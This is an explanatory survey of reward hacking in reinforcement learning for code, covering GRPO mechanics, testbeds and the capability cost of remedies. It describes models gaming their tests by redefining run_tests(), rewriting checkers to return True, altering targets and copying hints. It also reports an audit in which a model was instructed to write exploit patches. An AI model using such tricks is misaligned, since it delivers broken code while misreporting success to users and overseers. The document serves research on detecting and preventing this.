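# Suppressing reward hacking in reinforcement learning for code, and what it costs in capability

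## What is reward hacking in code training, and what would count as a capability cost?

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the measure used to train it without doing the task that the measure stands for. In language models that write code, it usually means writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem. It arises in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating existing text, and a computer scores them.

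Code suits reinforcement learning because a computer can run a program and check its output. In each training step, the model writes a response, called a rollout, to a programming problem. A script extracts the program and runs it against tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the output with the expected answer. The test results determine a number, the reward. An update then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely, and the process repeats with other problems. Most experiments on hacking use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts per problem and scores each against the others. No person reads the programs during this process, and the update reinforces any program that passes the tests.

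### Why passing and being correct come apart

For larger tasks, the tests often come from a software project's own history. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes a pipeline that takes a merged fix for a reported bug, separates the fix from its tests, and puts the project back into its broken state. A script then runs the tests on the model's code and returns pass or fail. Before anyone trains on the task, the script must return a fail for the broken project and a pass for the repaired one. This check is sensible, but it covers only those two programs, so it doesn't show whether the tests would reject a program that is wrong in some other way.

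A test suite can fail a correct program (a false negative), so that training discourages good work, or pass an incorrect one (a false positive), so that training encourages bad work. *The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. Ordinary false positives arise because the tests cover too little, whereas a hacking model actively exploits a loophole, for instance by fetching the reference solution from the internet.

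Thin test coverage alone makes the reward much less reliable. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about 3 tests per task, and compared the results with those from MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per task. In runs of the main 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed MBPP+, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5%). For the rest, the MBPP+ tests may be at fault. The programs read as honest attempts, and none involved tampering. Because the same wrong program passes the same thin tests every time, the error does not average out over training as random noise would.

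*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a single-author preprint first posted in June 2026 and revised in November, directly counts how often test suites accept wrong code. Rajan gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a bug report, the tests and the opening lines of the reference fix, and asked it for patches that would pass without solving the issue. A patch counted only if it passed when executed and behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one of a handful of probe inputs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted such a patch. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. On R2E-Gym, a collection that developers use for training, the count was between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks. One accepted patch looks up which functions are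 calling it and skips the fix only inside the two that test it.

The samples are small, and the 49 tasks come from only two projects. A patch that behaves differently from the reference is also not necessarily wrong. With the original attacker, the tests for only 4 of the 49 tasks accepted a patch that differed on an input mentioned in the bug report itself. The June version, since revised, put the rate at about 28.5%, but on three of the 14 tasks it had flagged, every passing "exploit" turned out to be the reference fix. Most importantly, the attacker was told to cheat, so its results show which patches the tests would accept, not necessarily the ones a model in training would find.

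Rajan's audit of actual training data comes closer to that. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, was trained on solutions that its developers kept because they passed the tests. Rajan executed 873 of these solutions whose text differed from the reference fix, and a model reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. A second model reviewer disagreed on some cases, which puts the range at 6.4 to 10.5%, and no person labelled any of them. So a modest share of wrong code passes the tests when nobody has asked for it, and the attack results suggest that a system that searches for such code, as reinforcement learning does, could find much more. Tests also reject correct solutions, and the preprint cites an OpenAI audit that found this in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

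### Five kinds of response

To count hacks, a researcher needs to check each response against both visible and hidden tests. The visible tests set the reward. They are easy to run but can be exploited. The hidden tests determine whether the solution is correct. They are stronger, and the response cannot influence them. It also helps to record whether each response contains a hack attempt, meaning an attempt to game the tests, for example by rewriting them or hard-coding the expected answers.

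Five classes follow. A correct response solves the problem and tries no tricks. A correct response with a hack attempt solves the problem and games the tests as well. A reward hack, or simply a hack, passes the visible tests without solving the problem. A failed attempt tries to game the tests and does not even pass the visible ones, and an ordinary failure is a wrong program that fails without any trickery. If every correct program passes the visible tests, the shares of all responses obey a simple identity:

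visible pass rate = true pass rate + hack rate

The true pass rate here is the share of responses that pass the hidden tests. The figures below are invented to show what can happen under the identity, using 100 responses before training and 100 after.

| Class of response | Passes visible tests | Solves the problem | Before training | After training with an open loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | 20 | 2 |
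| Correct with a hack attempt | yes | yes | 0 | 10 |
| Hack | yes | no | 1 | 75 |
| Failed attempt | no | no | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary failure | no | no | 78 | 8 |
| Visible pass rate | | | 21% | 87% |
| True pass rate | | | 20% | 12% |
| Hack rate | | | 1% | 75% |

The model now solves 12 problems, down from 20, even though its visible pass rate rose from 21% to 87%. A developer who watched only the reward would wrongly conclude that training had gone very well. Ten of the 12 solutions also contain a hack attempt, and the update reinforces both the solution and the attempt because they are in the same rewarded response.

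Researchers disagree about whether every wrong program that passes the tests counts as a hack. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Countdown-Code* that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. One of their examples is a program that should calculate the total time a target stays poisoned over a series of attacks. It mishandles overlapping attacks, but passes because no visible test contains an overlap. Counting by outcome would label this ordinary bug a hack. That method requires no judgement about intent and preserves the identity, but it groups honest mistakes with tricks. How much this matters depends on the environment.

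### Three testbeds

Outside the laboratory, developers rarely have hidden tests good enough to serve as ground truth, because they would use such tests for training. Researchers therefore build environments with a loophole they fully understand, and most of the controlled evidence on remedies comes from three such environments.

The first is a coding environment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The model is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which answers without first reasoning step by step. The problems are medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Wong and colleagues dropped those the model already solved in all 16 tries and kept 992 for training and 238 for testing. A response earns 3.0 points if it passes all unit tests and another 0.5 if its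 code compiles, so a correct solution earns 3.5.

The loophole comes from a statement at the end of the problem that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". If the response defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one and the real tests never run. Even a function that does nothing earns the full 3.5 points. Models in training also found less blatant versions, such as printing test values without checking them, testing only the examples from the problem statement, or writing tests that matched their own wrong answers. Neither the prompt nor the reward favours these methods over an honest solution. Wong and colleagues count a response as a hack if its solution passes its own run_tests() but fails the real tests. They put correct solutions that overwrite the function in a separate class. A response that does not define the function is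 run against the full test suite, so ordinary bugs are not counted as hacks.

The task in Countdown-Code is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives the puzzle in solution.py and the function that checks the answer in test.py, both as text, and returns edited versions of both files. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The visible reward is 1 if the returned test.py reports success and 0 otherwise, plus a small component for correct formatting. A separate true reward, which the model never sees in training, is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A hack is a response with a visible reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

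Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one trained model rewrote the checking function so that it always returned True. Another computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. The original check is exact, so a wrong answer can pass only if the response has altered one of the files, and comparing the files before and after catches every hack. However, the task is far from real programming, and most of the eight models did not hack when trained directly. Several began to only after fine-tuning on another model's solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated.

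*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an environment with editable tests, which is closer to the work of a coding agent. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, gets a competition problem from the CodeContests collection and has up to three turns to write code, see the test results and revise. It can edit both the solution and the test file. The basic reward is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise. In runs with a remedy, a weighted score from a detector that flags likely hacks is subtracted from that reward. Twelve hidden test cases per problem provide evidence of whether the solution is correct.

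Jiang and colleagues distinguish attempting a shortcut from succeeding with it. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, marks a response as a shortcut if the final files contain altered tests, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible inputs or some other bypass. A successful exploit is a shortcut that also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Among 15,200 recorded attempts on unseen problems with editable tests, 2,478 were shortcuts and only 333 were successful exploits. In the reinforcement-learning runs, "cheating" means passing the visible tests with a response that the judge marks as a shortcut, whether or not the solution is correct. An honest program with a bug that the visible tests miss therefore counts as an honest pass in those runs, although it would count as a hack if judged by test outcomes alone.

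HACKTRACE's prompt tells the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", which seems to invite shortcuts. When Jiang and colleagues removed the phrase, the share of shortcuts did not fall (19.5%, against 16.3% with it), so the opportunity to edit the tests seems to matter more than the wording. Some problems in the collection also include a visible test with a deliberately wrong expected value. A correct program fails that test, so the identity between the three rates does not hold for those problems.

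### A cost compared with what?

Suppose a developer now adds a remedy to the invented example above, such as a penalty that lowers the reward of flagged responses or screening that removes them from the update. After training, the model solves 22 problems in 100. Whether the remedy reduced the model's capability depends on what that score is compared with, and the literature contains three possible comparisons.

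The capability cost of a remedy for reward hacking depends on the baseline. Suppose a model trained with the remedy solves 22 problems. The no-loophole baseline is the same model trained on the same problems in an environment where the hack is impossible. If that model solves 30, the remedy has a capability cost of 8 problems, because the model would have learned more from training with sound tests. If the unmitigated run, trained with the loophole open and no remedy, solves 12, the remedy shows a gain of 10 over that run. If the model solved 20 before training, then training with the remedy still improved it by 2.

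These comparisons measure different things, however. The no-loophole baseline shows how much learning was lost, and it is the strictest test of whether a remedy is harmless. But it is available only in experiments, since a developer who knew how to close the loophole would close it and not need a penalty. The unmitigated run shows what the developer would get by doing nothing. This can be a very low standard, because once hacks have replaced correct solutions, a remedy that merely leaves the model as it was before training will look like a gain in capability. The comparison with the model before training catches a remedy that makes the model worse, but it misses lost learning. A penalty so disruptive that the model learned nothing would leave it at 20 and show a cost of zero.

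Measured capability also depends on whether the loophole stays open during the final test. If it does, a model that habitually hacks gets no credit for problems it could have solved, so its true pass rate reflects both its ability and its tendency to hack. Wong and colleagues disable the loophole when they measure performance, so the model must rely on its ability to solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues instead count the correct solutions the model produces while it can still edit the tests. A remedy could raise that count without improving the model's ability, just by getting it to attempt a real solution.

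In both testbeds, the apparent capability cost depends heavily on the comparison used. With a strong penalty in HACKTRACE, 16 to 17% of attempts passed honestly and also passed the hidden tests, against 3 to 6% in the unmitigated runs. That is a large gain over the unmitigated runs, but it doesn't show how much the model would have learned without a loophole. In the LeetCode environment, where all three comparisons are available, models trained with a penalty from a language-model judge ended far below the no-loophole baseline but slightly above their level before training, so the latter comparison alone could suggest that the penalty had no capability cost.

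## How does group-based optimisation reinforce a hack?

Penalties and screening both act on the update, so their effect depends on how the update would treat a hack without them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a variant of the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less computing power. PPO needs a second model, typically about as large as the one in training, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several responses to the same problem.

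### From rewards to an update

For each problem, the model writes K rollouts. DeepSeekMath used 64, and Wong and colleagues use 16 in their LeetCode environment. The tests give each rollout a reward. The training code then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

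The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so a rollout is reinforced only if it scores better than the others in its group, whatever its absolute reward.

A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The update makes the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and those of a rollout with a negative advantage less likely. It does so by adjusting the parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each rollout and then over the K rollouts:

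min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × KL

The ratio is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The clipped ratio is this ratio confined to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model wrote a token with probability 0.10. If the advantage is positive, the incentive to raise that probability ends at 0.12, and if it is negative, the incentive to lower it ends at 0.08. Clipping thus limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model, but doesn't change the direction. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so a hack that keeps earning positive advantages keeps becoming more likely.

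KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The weight β (0.04 in DeepSeekMath) sets how strongly the KL term holds the model near the reference. Many later projects set β to zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, justify this by arguing that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the model moves away from its starting point. That argument fails for tests with a loophole, because training can move the model towards the responses that the tests score wrongly. This doesn't establish whether the KL term would prevent such hacks.

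### One group in full

For example, a group of 16 rollouts might contain four hacks, 12 failures and no correct solutions. Under the LeetCode rewards, each hack earns 3.5 for passing the visible tests, and each failure earns 0.5 for code that compiles but fails.

The rewards add up to 4 × 3.5 + 12 × 0.5 = 20, so the mean is 1.25. Each hack lies 2.25 above the mean and each failure 0.75 below it. The squared differences add up to 4 × 2.25² + 12 × 0.75² = 27. Dividing by K − 1 = 15 gives a variance of 1.8, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 1.34. Each hack therefore gets an advantage of 2.25 / 1.34, or about +1.68, and each failure gets about −0.56. (Some implementations divide by K instead of K − 1, which would make the first figure 1.73.)

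The update therefore makes all four hacks more likely and all 12 failures less likely, including any honest attempt that was nearly correct. A penalty that lowered the hacks' reward below 0.5 would reverse both effects.

The same steps give a general formula. If k of the K rollouts pass and the rest all receive the same lower reward, the advantage of each pass is

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K k))

as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. The rewards themselves have dropped out. A pass worth 3.5 against 0.5 has the same advantage as a pass worth 1 against 0, and only the number of passes matters. For K = 16 the values are as follows.

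| Passes in the group (k) | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum over all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | +2.56 | −0.37 | 5.12 |
| 4 | +1.68 | −0.56 | 6.71 |
| 8 | +0.97 | −0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | +0.56 | −1.68 | 6.71 |
| 15 | +0.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

### Where a hack gains most

In a group of 16 responses, a hack that is the only pass gets an advantage of 3.75, almost seven times that of a hack that is one of 12 passes. The update therefore reinforces an individual hack most on problems that the model rarely passes, which tend to be the problems it can't solve. Even if the model hacks in only 1% of its responses to such a problem, a group has about a 15% chance of containing at least one hack, with few or no correct solutions to lower that hack's advantage.

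This is only true of individual rollouts, because the table also shows that the total push on the passes is greatest at an even split. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the update from a group of K rollouts with k passes equals √(k(K − k))/K times the difference between the average direction that favours the passes and the average direction that favours the failures. For K = 16, this factor is 0.24 with one pass and 0.50 with eight, so a lone hack produces about half the update that eight passes produce together.

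Hacks also make up an unusually large share of the passes in groups with few passes. Li, Wang and colleagues started LeetCode runs from a model that hacked in about a quarter of its rollouts, and checked passes against the real tests. In the first five steps, 55.4 to 62.5% of the passes they checked in the groups with the fewest passes were hacks, compared with 43.9 to 45.9% in randomly chosen groups. However, in runs where a mild correction failed to stop the hacking, about half of the hacks early on were in groups with at least 12 passes, and that share later rose above 80%. Each hack in those groups received relatively little reinforcement.

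As a hack spreads, the failures in a group come to produce the strongest training signal. Suppose 15 rollouts hack and one makes an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success. The honest attempt's advantage is −3.75 if it fails and zero if it succeeds, because all 16 rollouts then pass. Its average advantage is therefore −3, so the update discourages honest attempts even though they would sometimes succeed.

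When every rollout in a group passes, the rewards produce no update, because each reward equals the mean. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero.) The same holds when every rollout fails. Such groups are common in ordinary training. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. Once all rollouts for a problem pass by cheating, the rewards for that problem no longer reinforce the hack, but they don't lead the model back to solving the problem either.

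### Hacks and correct solutions in the same group

If two of the four passes in the worked group were correct solutions, all four would still get +1.68, because the visible tests reward them equally. Whether hacks or solutions are reinforced more then depends on how often the model produces each.

In theory, training could leave the ratio of hacks to genuine solutions unchanged among a model's passes. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about the best possible model under a reward with a KL term. For each problem, that model shifts probability from failures to passes but keeps the passes in their original proportions. If 5% of a model's passes on some problem were hacks before training, 5% would still be hacks afterwards.

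Hacking can increase greatly even if training doesn't favour hacks over correct solutions on any problem. Suppose a model trains on two problems. On the easy one, 50% of its responses are correct solutions and 0.5% are hacks. On the hard one, none are correct and 1% are hacks. Across both problems, hacks make up about 3% of passing responses. If training then turns every response into a pass while keeping the ratio of hacks to solutions within each problem, hacks become about 1% of responses on the easy problem and 100% on the hard one, or about 50% overall.

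In practice, training also changes the proportions of different responses to the same problem. If two responses earn equal reward, the one that starts out more likely tends to become even more likely relative to the other, because it appears in more rollouts and so is reinforced more. Li, Pandey and Chen give the rate for a simplified model with separate parameters for each problem: the gap grows in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities and to the share of rollouts that still fail. This favours the solution on a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and hacks 2% of the time, but it favours the hack on a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time and hacks 1% of the time.

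GRPO in its usual form also assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout, because the response gets a single score that doesn't show which lines made the tests pass. If a response contains a correct solution and redefines run_tests(), the redefinition gets the same positive advantage as the solution, even though the solution would have passed without it. DeepSeekMath also describes a version that scores each reasoning step separately, but this requires another model to do the scoring, since a unit test checks only the finished program.

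The original formula adds another asymmetry by averaging over the tokens in each rollout before averaging over rollouts. A 50-token hack and a 200-token solution with the same advantage carry the same total weight, so each token of the hack gets four times as much. Liu and colleagues describe this as a bias towards short responses when the advantage is positive and long ones when it is negative. Their experiments were on mathematics, not cheating, but a program that skips the work is often short, so the bias could reinforce it. The bias doesn't affect the LeetCode and Countdown-Code runs of Li, Wang and colleagues, which average over all tokens together.

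### Dropping the standard deviation, and other variants

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems where nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all pass. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. Their method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both this division and the averaging by response length, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. With the LeetCode rewards, a hack's advantage is 2.81 if it is the only pass, 2.25 if it is one of four passes and 0.75 if it is one of 12. A hack still gains most where passes are rare, but the advantage of a single pass is now less than four times that of one among 12, instead of almost seven times.

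The effect on whole groups is larger. Under GRPO, a group with one pass produces 48% as large an update as an evenly split group, other things being equal, compared with 23% without the division. Dr. GRPO should therefore reduce the influence of a rare hack on a hard problem, but it reduces the influence of a rare correct solution by the same amount. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, each reduced to a single probability of success, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The size of the reward also matters again under Dr. GRPO, because doubling all rewards doubles the advantages.

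REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout's reward with the mean of the other rollouts' rewards instead of the whole group's mean. *Back to Basics* (2024) brought this estimator, first proposed in 2019, to language-model training. In the worked group, a hack receives a reward of 3.5 and the other 15 rewards average 1.1, so the hack's advantage is 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4, compared with 2.25 under Dr. GRPO. For a group of K rollouts, RLOO's advantage is always K/(K − 1) times Dr. GRPO's, here 16/15, so the two methods reinforce a hack almost equally. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO and RLOO differ in practice mainly in where the KL term enters and whether they clip the policy ratio.

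Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, or *DAPO* (2025), keeps the division by the standard deviation but discards groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail, and samples more problems until mixed groups fill the batch. It averages over all tokens together, which removes the advantage of short responses described above. It also sets the upper clipping limit further from 1 than the lower one, so the probability of unlikely tokens can rise faster, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains. DAPO also drops the KL term, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) links dropping it to wider exploration.

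Most of these changes could plausibly also speed up a hack. The filter relies on the checker, so if the tests are exploitable, it keeps a group with one successful hack and 15 failures but drops a group of 16 failures with no hack. A hack that the model has rarely tried also includes some low-probability tokens, and the higher limit lets their probabilities rise further. But DAPO introduced these changes to make learning from sound rewards more efficient, and they also help the model learn rare correct solutions.

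### Which method is most susceptible?

The experimental evidence doesn't support ranking the methods for code. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to hack on mathematics and competition-style programming problems. In one coding setup the prompt contained the solution, and in another the checker accepted any program containing the keyword "else". Models trained with RLOO learned to exploit the loopholes. A GRPO comparison showed the same trend in the paper's detection score, which measures how early in its written reasoning a model could already have obtained the reward. Hacking therefore isn't limited to one method, but the similar trend doesn't show that models hack equally often or equally soon under both.

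Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank the methods in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, but on questions about images. Their models had to either answer a question or refuse it as unsafe. In a deliberately extreme test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. After training with GRPO, 48 to 53% of responses showed hacking, compared with 67 to 68% for RLOO. DAPO's rate was 67.2% in a model with 2 billion parameters, 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues call GRPO the most consistently resistant method, although DAPO did slightly better at 8 billion parameters.

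They suggest that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. The formulas partly support this. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the 6-point gap between the two rewards, while RLOO's advantage includes the gap in full. But DAPO also divides by the standard deviation, and at 2 billion parameters it hacked about as much as RLOO, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation. It's also doubtful that the algorithms would rank the same way in programming, because this ranking comes from rewarding one fixed phrase, and a programming model must first discover a loophole and then write code that uses it.

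There appears to be no direct comparison of the methods on code with an open loophole. The closest is in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, where Li, Wang and colleagues trained Countdown-Code models with and without the division by the standard deviation, but always with a remedy in place. The remedy suppressed hacking in both versions, so the runs don't show which version would hack more without it.

### How problems influence one another

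The explanation so far treats each problem separately, but all problems update the same parameters, so an update that makes a response more likely on one problem often makes similar responses more likely on others. This matters because some hacks, such as replacing run_tests(), pass on every problem in the LeetCode environment, whereas a program with hard-coded outputs passes only on the problem with those outputs.

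A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose a wrong answer passes on a share u of all problems, the model is equally likely to give it on each of them, and the model's visible pass rate on every problem is V. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no division by the standard deviation, the answer gets an average advantage of 1 − V where the tests accept it and −V where they reject it. Averaged over all problems, the push is

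u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A wrong answer that works on a quarter of the problems therefore becomes more likely while the model passes 10% of the time, but less likely once the model passes 60% of the time. At that point, the decrease from problems where the answer fails outweighs the increase from problems where it works. If the answer works on every problem (u = 1), training keeps reinforcing it until the model passes every time. Li, Pandey and Chen derive a more general version of this result. They warn that it covers only one of several influences of comparable size, so it indicates a tendency but can't predict the outcome of a run.

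The experiment testing this idea uses a very artificial task. The problems are the 64 multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9, and each answer is one of the 100 strings from 00 to 99. The model has 101,706 parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than the models in the coding experiments, and was trained from scratch. It didn't discover a loophole, because the wrong answers were put into its initial training data. The task is small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer exactly.

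In every condition, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. The conditions differed in how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share rose to 16.0%, and true accuracy ended at 84.0%.

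For the second result, the final share of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 56% across ten runs, with a median of 11%, which was below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, however, the shared wrong answer grew in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average, while the single-problem answers still declined. With sampled GRPO and groups of eight, single-problem answers fell by 10 points and the universal one rose by 66. At still higher learning rates, even the single-problem answers grew and accuracy collapsed. At every learning rate where training converged, the model ended up hacking more when many problems accepted the same wrong answer than when few did.

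To check whether shared parameters were responsible, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the model and trained that copy only on that problem. The copies started out identical and took the same number of steps. The effect of sharing a wrong answer almost vanished, and the copies were still 95.9% accurate with the universal wrong answer.

A further experiment compared two ways a developer could repair a test suite. The checker now accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one that it accepted on every problem and one that it accepted only on that problem. One repair made the checker reject the universal answer and the other made it reject all the single-problem answers, so both eliminated the same number of errors. After training, true accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points, with a 95% interval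 of 22 to 55. The reward was at least 0.973 out of 1 in every case, so a developer could not have detected the gap from the reward. Shared parameters explain only part of the gap, because 6 points remained when each problem had separate parameters. Those 6 points account for most of the 7.8-point gap but little of the 38-point gap.

Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that the same mechanism could explain why studies of language models disagree. Zhang examined thin MBPP tests, which accept different wrong programs on different tasks, and found that such programs did not become more common within tasks during training. In Countdown-Code, rewriting the test file works on every puzzle, and reinforcement learning greatly amplified a small amount of cheating. Both results fit this explanation, but the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and starting data. Nobody has yet measured in a real coding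 model how strongly a hack on one problem promotes the same hack on another.

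## What happens to correct solutions when hacking is left alone?

When a model trains with a loophole it can exploit and no countermeasure, hacks can grow from almost none to most of its responses within about 200 steps. In a December 2025 version of the LeetCode environment, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite run_tests() in 0.09% of its responses before training. It found the loophole and started exploiting it after 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its responses to test problems were hacks, compared with about 0% for the same model trained without the loophole.

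The hack rate alone doesn't show how many correct solutions were lost. Another 14% of responses solved the problem and also overwrote the function, leaving 7% for everything else, so the true pass rate with the loophole open was between 14% and 21%. Towards the end of some runs, hacks with no correct solution replaced even these correct responses, because the fake tests already guaranteed the reward and solving the problem added nothing to it.

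### The loss with the loophole closed

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two other small models on medium and hard LeetCode problems with the same rewards and a similar loophole. They also trained both models without the loophole, and they closed the loophole for all accuracy tests. HumanEval, like MBPP, is a collection of short Python exercises, and the models were not trained on either.

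| Model and training | Hack rate, loophole open | LeetCode, loophole closed | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unmitigated | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, no loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unmitigated | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no loophole | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

When Phi-4-mini is trained with the loophole and no mitigation, it solves less than a tenth as many LeetCode problems as when it is trained without the loophole. Wu and Tang give no scores from before training, so it's unclear how much of this gap is ability the model lost and how much is ability it never gained.

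They treat accuracy with the loophole closed as a direct measure of the ability to solve problems. But a model that has learned to answer LeetCode prompts with an empty solution and a fake test function will fail those problems even if it could have solved some of them. The other two benchmarks suggest that this happened to Phi-4-mini, which can still write programs. Its score is 92% lower on LeetCode, but only 16% lower on HumanEval and 8% lower on MBPP. Much of the LeetCode loss may come from a habit that the training prompts trigger. However, LeetCode problems are harder, so a modest loss of skill could lower scores proportionally more there.

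Models with nearly the same hack rate can differ greatly in accuracy. Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B without mitigation. It hacked in 79.0% of its responses, almost exactly as often as Llama-3.2-3B, but still solved 11.5% of the LeetCode problems with the loophole closed. That was well below the 20.1% it reached when they trained it with a penalty.

### Hacks that replace solutions

A model may also abandon a task it can learn. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows this with a small artificial task that involves no programming. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and the model must apply it to a string of six digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 22, for example, the string 121121 becomes 122212122212. The visible check covers only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contains a hint that has the last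 two digits right but at least one mistake in the others, so copying the hint is a hack.

Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers, so it could already hack when reinforcement learning began. They then ran GRPO for only 20 rounds, with 16 responses per round, and repeated this with five random seeds.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
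|---|---|---|
| Visible pass rate | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| True pass rate | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hack rate | 39.1% | 97.2% |

All five runs moved in the same direction, and so did five more that started from a different mixture. When Moya and colleagues added corrections based on audits of the accepted answers, the same starting model reached a true pass rate of 97.2% in the same number of rounds. So the model could learn the task, but without audits the reward led it to copy hints instead.

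Khalifa and colleagues observed a similar displacement in Countdown-Code. Some of their models began hacking once their true reward had stopped rising, while others stopped producing correct solutions that they had produced earlier.

### When correct solutions begin to fall

Hacks and correct solutions can increase together for a while. If V is the visible pass rate and q is the hack share of passes, then

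true pass rate = V(1 − q)

Suppose 50% of a model's responses pass the tests (V) and 20% of those passing responses are hacks (q), so that 40% of all responses are correct. If training raises V to 60% and q to 30%, the correct share rises to 42%. If V then reaches 90% and q reaches 60%, the correct share falls to 36%. Moya and colleagues show that, over a very small step, correct solutions decline when V times the increase in q is larger than (1 − q) times the increase in V. Once nearly every response passes, V has little room to rise, so any further growth in hacking replaces correct solutions.

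They also derive when q grows. The derivation assumes infinitely small updates, exact averages instead of samples, no division by the standard deviation, and a check that accepts every correct response. Let h, c and f be the directions in which a small change to the parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of hacks, correct solutions and failures. The logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct solutions then changes at the rate

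V(1 − V) × [(h − c)·(c − f) + q‖h − c‖²]

The first term in the brackets is positive if the changes that turn failures into correct solutions also favour hacks over correct solutions, and negative if they work against hacks. The second term is never negative and increases with q, because hacks contribute more to the update when they make up more of the rewarded responses. A hack can therefore decline while it is rare but grow if it starts out common.

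In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the effect on correct solutions depended on how many of the initial passes were hacks. The simulation had eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, and two-thirds of the responses passed at the start. When 10% of those passes were hacks, the true pass rate rose throughout the recorded period. When 30% were hacks, it rose at first and then fell, so a researcher who stopped that run early would have missed the harm done by the flawed check. When 50% were hacks, it fell from the beginning.

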